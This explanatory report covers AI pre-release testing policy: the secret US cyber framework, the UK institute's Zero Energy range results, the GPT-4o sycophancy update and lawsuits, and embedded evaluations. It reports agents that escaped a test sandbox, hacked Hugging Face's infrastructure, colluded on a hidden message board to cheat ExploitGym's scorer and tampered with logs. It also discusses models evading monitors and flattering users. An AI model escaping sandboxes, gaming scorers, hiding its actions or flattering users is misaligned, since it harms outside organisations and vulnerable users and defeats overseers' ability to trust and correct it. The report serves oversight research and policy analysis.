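The British institute publishes its own research agenda. In May 2024 it reported testing models' abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and acting as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. It has since tested for more propensities, for instance by checking a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment. It also studies how models persuade people and how a question's wording affects a model's tendency to flatter, though much of this is general research rather than testing before release.

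In both countries, officials choose what to test, but developers can decline to take part. A government that asked to test something embarrassing to a company could lose its access, at least if it had no other way to put pressure on that company, though the US government turned out to have one.

### The 2026 US framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government on such models.

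Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which could come before the public release, although press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

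On August 3, the White House announced that the framework was complete but wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft went to Washington the next day to review it. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to publish the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and the order doesn't require it to.

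Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (August 12, 2026) reported that the framework applies to proprietary models with the most advanced hacking abilities and excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials were still working on testing standards and on the roles of NIST and the government's cybersecurity agency. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

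| Question | What the public knows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities? | Advanced cyber capabilities | The order |
| Which models? | Proprietary ones with top hacking ability | Press reports |
| What threshold? | The NSA's director applies it, but its level is secret | The order |
| Which tests and measures? | Nothing specific | The process is classified |
| Who sees the results? | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | The order |
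| Which partners get early access? | Nothing specific | Undisclosed |

The order therefore reveals the main category, which covers only one of the four risks that the EU's Code makes mandatory, cyber offence. It leaves out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. CAISI may well test for some of these under its own agreements with developers, but the framework gives it no visible reason to.

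Excluding open models is also hard to justify for long. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an ability that gets a closed model covered today could appear in an uncovered open model within months. The institute cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

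### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The government had already shown that it could keep a model off the market. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The models returned on July 1. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic to "fortify security" while they were off the market.

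It is reasonable to infer, though not documented, that officials acted because of what the models could do, particularly their ability to hack. In April, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had become the first to complete one of the British institute's simulated attacks on a company network. But export controls restrict who can obtain a technology, and their use doesn't show how a model scored on a test.

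It is even less clear which tests, if any, informed the decision. The withdrawal came ten days after Trump's order, when the agencies still had 50 days to finish the classified process. Officials might have used an early version of that process, CAISI's own results, Anthropic's results, or intelligence unrelated to testing. "Security" is also ambiguous. It could mean stronger safeguards against misuse or better protection against theft of the models, and a tester would check these in different ways.

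So the government decided whether people could use two of the world's most advanced models, and outsiders can't tell what standard the models first failed and then met. Other developers presumably concluded that it was safer to cooperate. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has seen a competitor lose two models for nearly three weeks will not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary test.

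### What the British institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more about its hacking tests. It reported that in April Mythos Preview finished the whole attack on a test network called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute also published the number of runs and the token limits, so readers can judge how much effort went into the tests.

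It even publishes findings that reflect badly on its own work. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and it later disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Readers who know about the cheating can treat the scores with more caution. If models cheat in the classified American tests, only people with access to the results can do the same.

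CAISI has also published some results. In July 2026, it and the British institute released a joint assessment, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. This finding doesn't help anyone judge how the government tests the American models.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, is a good example of what outsiders can learn from a public report. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself from start to finish. The network belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research.

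The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one and followed many standard defensive practices.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

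| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours reported in headlines and cost about $50. A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of how the model performs on this network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had at most about a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But the model might do worse on a hospital's network or a power company's, and another twelve runs on Zero Energy wouldn't show whether it does.

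The conditions also limit what the result means. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains them in detail:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It was measuring what the models could do, not what a customer could get them to do. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team.
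- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That left the models fewer ways in, but also less to find their way through.
- The models had no internet access.

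The missing security team matters most when judging whether real companies are safe. The test can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access once someone noticed them, or do serious damage to a live network. In a typical run, GPT-6.2 Astra spent 15 hours inside a network where nobody was looking for it. A good security team would have had those hours to spot the attack and respond, though the model might have managed to stay hidden.

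The setup error leaves a different gap because it gave the models a head start on breaking into the network. Breaking in is a separate problem from moving around inside, and the institute plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with more time, better tools or internet access. Even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with a bigger budget. The institute also saw original security research in its ranges for the first time, with both Astra models testing hypotheses and building their own tools. It had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used.

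OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute says its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a "hardened" target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability. But a hardened network may have nobody monitoring it, so a model can qualify this way without showing that it could get past a security team.

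The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17, and the institute's report came out two weeks later, so customers couldn't read the results until they already had the model.

### Should the list be secret?

The White House hasn't explained its secrecy. Forlini notes that the White House could be protecting national security or avoiding input from outside experts. There are decent arguments for keeping at least part of the process secret.

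Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, particularly if the test used real weaknesses in systems that hospitals or power stations still run. Developers could also train a model on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident. Under the US framework, a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it and avoid the designation. Replacing a spoiled test also takes a long time, since Zero Energy took five months to build.

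But these arguments, like those for hiding the Chinese regulators' questions, give little reason to hide the categories, the model version, the number of attempts or whether anyone was defending the network. The British institute published all of this for Zero Energy, so outsiders know that the result provides little evidence about defended networks.

Secrecy about the list is a serious problem because outsiders can't check what it covers. A hospital's security chief might know of a common kind of attack that the NSA's tests leave out, but she can't point out the omission if she isn't allowed to read the list. Axios notes that companies outside the process, researchers and even US allies have to guess how it works.

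Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Making the rules both secret and voluntary is worse than doing either alone, because a secret but mandatory test would at least apply to every developer, and a voluntary test with public criteria would let people see who had declined it and why that mattered.

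If the government considers even the categories too sensitive to publish, it could let outside experts with security clearance review the list and publish their opinion of its coverage, noting anything they had to leave out. METR did something similar when Anthropic redacted its evidence. The June order already allows officials to share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate", so they wouldn't need a new order.

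## The GPT-4o sycophancy update, a harm that was not on the list

When governments test AI models before release, they look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that caused trouble without adding any such ability. The update made the model far too eager to please, which none of OpenAI's release tests had measured. The company withdrew the update within days.

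Sycophancy is a propensity rather than a capability. A sycophantic model tends to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. For example, it might tell a user who is quitting his job to sell candles that the plan is brilliant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes worse behaviour than flattery, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

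### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

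The longer account, from May 2, explains that OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

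### What the release tests covered

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated quality tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether answers feel helpful and appropriate | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects like suicide and health | No failure reported |
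| Tests for hallucination and deception | Mainly used to track progress | No result reported |
| A/B test, which compares versions on real users | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy | No release test | |
| Emotional reliance on the model | Research only, outside the release process | |

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Emotional reliance wasn't a new idea either. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to a randomised trial of chatbots' psychological effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

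The safety tests were designed mostly around users who might cause harm. Sycophancy puts users at risk even when they do nothing wrong, so a tester trying to extract forbidden information is unlikely to notice it.

External red-teamers probably never saw the update. OpenAI uses them for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, but it expected this change to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance. A company also sets the scope of outside testing when it decides which releases are important enough to test.

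### Would a longer list have caught it?

A sycophancy test would probably have helped, and OpenAI could have run one without first discovering a new kind of harm. It could have given the model a set of bad plans and false beliefs, counted how often the model endorsed them, and compared that rate with the previous version's.

But adding sycophancy to the list might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already tested for hallucination and deception, and mostly used the results to track progress. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, it could have launched the update despite a terrible score because the A/B test results were good. Single-question tests might also have missed flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

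The staff testers had noticed something they had no score for. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive A/B test and sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was weak evidence on this question because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings, so the model would naturally do well on them.

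This case casts some doubt on whether outcome-based evaluation can make up for an incomplete list. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers in actual use, but nobody checked whether the answers were good for them.

The testers sensed that something was wrong, but that falls short of catching the problem. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Their unease justified delaying the launch a few days to find the cause, though a company that cancelled every launch that felt slightly off to someone might release very little. With a sycophancy test, they could have turned a vague feeling into a number that managers would find harder to overrule.

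OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

### The tests OpenAI added in October

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. But its standard safety tests still didn't cover emotional reliance, or mental-health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm. OpenAI added both on October 27, six months after the GPT-4o update (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

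OpenAI first wrote taxonomies describing the signs of each problem and what good and bad answers look like. It then checked its definitions with outside experts, retrained the model and measured the results. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. The emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, such as neglecting real relationships for it. The mental-health test covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania.

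OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that the company's policies allowed. It includes scores for the August model on tests that didn't exist when that model launched.

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, where the user shows intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
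| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The August model scored at least 65% on each of the eleven older tests in this set, so its two worst results were in the two categories that nobody could look up at launch. Those two scores don't mean that it mishandled most such conversations in everyday use, because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI built the older tests the same way, but it had presumably had more time to fix those problems.

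The October scores may also make the new model look better than it is. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental-health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. It then estimated that the October update cut poor answers in difficult mental-health conversations by another 65%. Together, these figures imply a fall of about 74% since GPT-4o. When clinicians compared 677 answers from the October model and GPT-4o, they found 39% fewer poor answers from the October model. The figures needn't match, because they come from different sets of conversations, but the gap is a reason to trust the clinicians more than the automated scores. The clinicians themselves agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

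### How common these conversations are

OpenAI also estimated how often the problems come up in actual use. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
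| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide covers more than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially, because small errors matter a lot when the problem is this rare. Suppose that 0.04% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detection system finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else.

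share flagged = (0.04% × 0.8) + (99.96% × 0.04%) ≈ 0.07%

The system would classify 99.9% of users correctly, but more than half of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't give the error rates.

The figures also include signs of distress whatever their cause. Many of these people would have been unwell even if they had never used ChatGPT, and some may have got good advice from it. Since the estimates describe use in autumn 2025, they can't show how many people the April update harmed.

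These rates help explain why the A/B test was so reassuring. In a trial with 10,000 users, only about 15 would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, and about seven signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the new model were disastrous for all of them, the average rating would barely move.

### What the lawsuits allege

People who say ChatGPT harmed them have filed dozens of private lawsuits. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o encouraged Lines on the day he attempted suicide. In an earlier complaint on behalf of another user, Tech Justice Law (2025) calls GPT-4o itself the "defective product". That claim covers much more than the faulty update's four days in April, because OpenAI responded to the update by reverting to an earlier GPT-4o.

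In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that the company put speed and profit ahead of safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's overly supportive answers.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

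The states also claim that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety tests, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's account of the April update could help both sides. In it, OpenAI admits that staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, which suggests that at least some of the harm was foreseeable. But OpenAI also says that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for "deeply personal advice", and that this hadn't been a primary focus.

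OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It wants states to set policies for the whole industry. It also says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, but that figure is of little use for judging harms that affect a fraction of a percent of users.

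These are allegations, and a complaint gives only one side's account of a conversation. They may also describe older versions of ChatGPT. The Associated Press notes that all of the states' evidence could predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has since said that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

In December 2025, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. They asked developers to test models for "sycophantic or delusional outputs" before release and to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, The Epoch Times reported. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

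### How OpenAI tests for these harms now

OpenAI's newer tests use simulated users who try to draw the model into bad answers over a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The conversation adapts to the model's replies, and the grader checks every answer instead of only the last. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model's answers complied with policy 99.9% of the time on mental health, 96.3% on emotional reliance and 91.3% on self-harm.

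A score per answer can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If 96.3% of answers comply and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 answers is:

1 − 0.963²⁰ ≈ 53%

Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real figure may be much lower, but the published score isn't enough to tell. OpenAI could also report the share of conversations that contain a failure.

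OpenAI combines these tests with monitoring of actual use. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance. The company said the drop wasn't statistically significant and promised to investigate it. When it tried the model on real users, it found no increase in bad answers.

GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also tested Astra against stricter rules for users under 18, in six categories that include emotional reliance and eating disorders. One safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. The work OpenAI described on recognising risks that become clear only over time covered self-harm and harm to others, so it did not include slow-growing emotional dependence.

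The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental-health tests check only whether the model broke a policy, not whether its answer helped or harmed the user. The criticism is fair, because a model could give a desperate person a phone number and politely end the conversation without breaking a rule or helping them. OpenAI would have to follow people over time, as researchers do in controlled trials, to find out whether the answers helped. OpenAI also writes the policies and the tests itself, even if clinicians advise it.

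### When the harm comes first

OpenAI builds many of its tests from real users' difficult conversations. This makes the tests realistic, but it also means someone usually has to have a bad conversation before OpenAI can test for it.

Some of this harm was avoidable in 2025. OpenAI had named sycophancy in its Model Spec and studied emotional reliance before the update, but it added release tests for them only afterward. For a harm that nobody has thought of, the best a company can do may be to limit how many people encounter it first. Letting volunteers try a model early would do that, though people who enjoy testing new models may include few of those most at risk.

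## The 2026 agent incidents and the move to testing safety claims

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had planned to give a few volunteers early access to some new models. That would not have helped in the best-documented case, because the agents were running on models that OpenAI was still testing internally.

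### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests that the company later used for GPT-6 Astra. Each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet and other systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents got around the restrictions on internet access and compromised the infrastructure behind the live service of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

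METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their investigation as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days cooperating to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

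According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on August 5 and published a 37-page account on August 26, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report.

### Why "cyber" on the list was not enough

OpenAI, the EU and the British and American governments had all included hacking on their capability lists. The agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack.

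A good score on ExploitGym suggests that a model can attack a computer system. It doesn't show whether the model will attack one without being told to, whether hundreds of copies will help one another cheat, or whether the company's staff will notice. Cheating also makes the score less useful, since an agent that fools the scorer may not have exploited the vulnerabilities it was tested on.

A longer list would have helped with some of this. The EU's Code names loss of control as a mandatory risk and "lawlessness" as a propensity, and a tester could have used either as a reason to look for agents that ignore their limits. But the sandbox and the monitoring belonged to OpenAI, and an outside tester who runs a copy of the model on her own computers never sees them, whatever her list covers.

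Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.

The timing argument is hard to rebut, because a test run after a break-in can't prevent it. There is also some evidence that the tendency behind the incident can grow during training. Apollo Research reports that in its earlier work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning went on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores, so if it finds a way to fool the scorer, it can learn to do so again.

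Outsiders working inside OpenAI might not have caught the problem either, since OpenAI's own employees had full access and missed it. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in companies wanting more of it.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic provides a better argument for examining a company's internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The exercise was small, but it tested the type of safeguard that failed to alert OpenAI in July.

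### An investigation with limits

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Fortune notes that OpenAI's own report also covers the period before the attack and the days after it. OpenAI therefore set the scope even though the review started from a real incident rather than a list of capabilities.

The three investigators also had only six days in total at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

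Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so, which makes the published findings more credible. But the restrictions on dates and access had already limited what the investigators could learn. They were much better able to describe what the agents did than to explain why the models were inclined to do it.

METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations of such incidents. As The Decoder reports, it wants investigators to be able to:

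- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments, to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents happened during training.

If such a search finds thousands of training episodes in which a model tricked a scorer and received a high score, those episodes are a plausible cause, but the link could also be a coincidence. METR says an even more thorough investigation could include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. If a model trained without those episodes no longer cheats, the explanation becomes much stronger.

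Retraining a large model is expensive and a full investigation could take a long time, so METR also suggests narrower initial investigations that would give the public the basic facts sooner. This seems sensible, as long as they don't become a reason to skip the full investigation.

On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people have actually seen AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

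### OpenAI's September document

OpenAI had announced on September 22 that it would let outsiders examine its models earlier in development. It also published a document by Lama Ahmad on what it wants them to assess. Ahmad leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts and was first author on its 2024 red-teaming paper.

The document is based on safety claims, which can be tested with evidence, and on the safety cases that a company builds from them. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) explains that OpenAI wants each claim to include its assumptions and the risks it covers, and each safety case to include its uncertainties and the remaining risk.

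The document names four areas for outside assessment, beginning with safety cases. The safety cases may cover training, evaluation, internal use or public release, and OpenAI expects several organisations to assess different parts according to their expertise. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether training rewards deception, cheating or getting around restrictions, and whether the team followed the conditions in its own safety case.

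That last check would have been useful in July. A safety case for testing agents might depend on the agents being unable to reach the internet. An assessor could then try to escape the sandbox, or look for signs that an agent had already done so. The company would only have to write down what it is relying on, without defining a new category of risk.

Assessors would also test OpenAI's safeguards, with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how a system works. They would check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from making people more capable in hacking or biology. OpenAI also wants authorised testing under realistic conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes.

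Seven principles govern how the work should run. Under them, developers get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and can request redactions. The delay makes sense when a report would reveal a weakness that attackers could use. It's harder to justify when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules, because the delay then mostly protects the company.

The document covers misalignment, which OpenAI's May playbook set aside, and it starts from safety claims instead of subjects such as cybersecurity. OpenAI says assessors should be able to "identify risks we may have missed". Their ability to do this depends on who writes the claims and how much access assessors get to test them.

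### From a category to a claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. It focuses on scheming, and Apollo has identified four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence. They all concern subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. As Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) puts them, in slightly different words:

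1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Testing the claim about internal deployment, which is the use of a model within the company that built it, leads to a very different test from working from the category "loss of control". A tester who received that category could invent a few tempting situations, run the model in them and report the results. Both approaches are reasonable.

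| | Category: "loss of control" | Claim: "The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment" |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Situations that they choose or invent | Records of the model's actual work at the company |
| What counts against the developer? | Whatever evaluators decide is a failure | A single genuine attempt |
| What if some records are missing? | They may never need them | They can't confirm the claim for that work |
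| When is the work complete? | When time runs out or the planned tests are done | When the evidence covers all the internal use that the claim describes |

To check the claim, evaluators need enough access to learn which teams used the model and for what, which of that work OpenAI monitored, and what happened when the monitors raised an alarm. If OpenAI withholds one team's records, the evaluators can identify exactly which part of the claim they couldn't check. When a developer asks outsiders to test a category instead of a claim, it can give them less access and still say truthfully that they tested the category.

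The word "never" also makes the claim very demanding. Suppose that a company's agents carry out ten million tasks in a year, and evaluators read a random sample of 3,000 without finding any subversion. If they would have recognised every attempt, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

But 0.1% of ten million tasks is 10,000, so the company could have had thousands of attempts that the sample missed. To support the claim, it would need to monitor nearly all the tasks and show that its monitors catch such attempts.

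Evaluators therefore need evidence on whether the monitors can detect subversion. A model that can hide its intentions could get past the monitors without leaving anything suspicious. Since GPT-6 Astra has some control over its written reasoning, evaluators can't assume that the reasoning would reveal its intentions. If the monitors can't detect subversion, a year without alarms is very weak evidence that none took place.

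Claims can also be too narrow. Escaping from a sandbox would be subversion on Apollo's definition, because the sandbox is a form of control. But an agent with permission to use the internet might break into a supplier's database to finish a task. This would harm the supplier without necessarily undermining any of the mechanisms the developer uses to control the agent. A developer could therefore make all four claims honestly and still have an agent that does this.

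Claims can leave out harms, just as a taxonomy can. The advantage of a safety case is that the developer has to argue that the risks of a whole activity are under control. If the activity is giving agents access to the internet and no claim covers harm to other organisations, the argument is incomplete, and an assessor can say so without waiting for someone to add a category. This only works if assessors may criticise the whole safety case, not just the claims the developer assigns to them.

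### Pledges and a deadline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company was "unilaterally committing" to bringing in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. He considered these evaluators key to verifying that AI companies follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on September 12 by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

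The White House accord of September 29 then set a year-end deadline for auditors. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16 and said this met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds the claim plausible but objects that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise.

A company can also meet a deadline for bringing in auditors without having results by then. One of OpenAI's four pilots starts in early December and lasts six weeks, and another lasts four months, so neither will finish by the end of the year.

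### The four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | What misaligned behaviour arose in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? |
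| Duration | Four months | A first phase, with a separate study of monitoring also planned | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Access | Selected models, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its behaviour and monitoring | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents | Model internals |
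| Who grants more access? | OpenAI is involved before substantive talks with staff it hasn't pre-approved | OpenAI has to agree to the access | OpenAI | — |
| Publication limits | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. Staff remarks need its confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI may redact confidential information | The same, and no results on internal-only models | OpenAI may redact confidential information. Its own researchers are the main audience |

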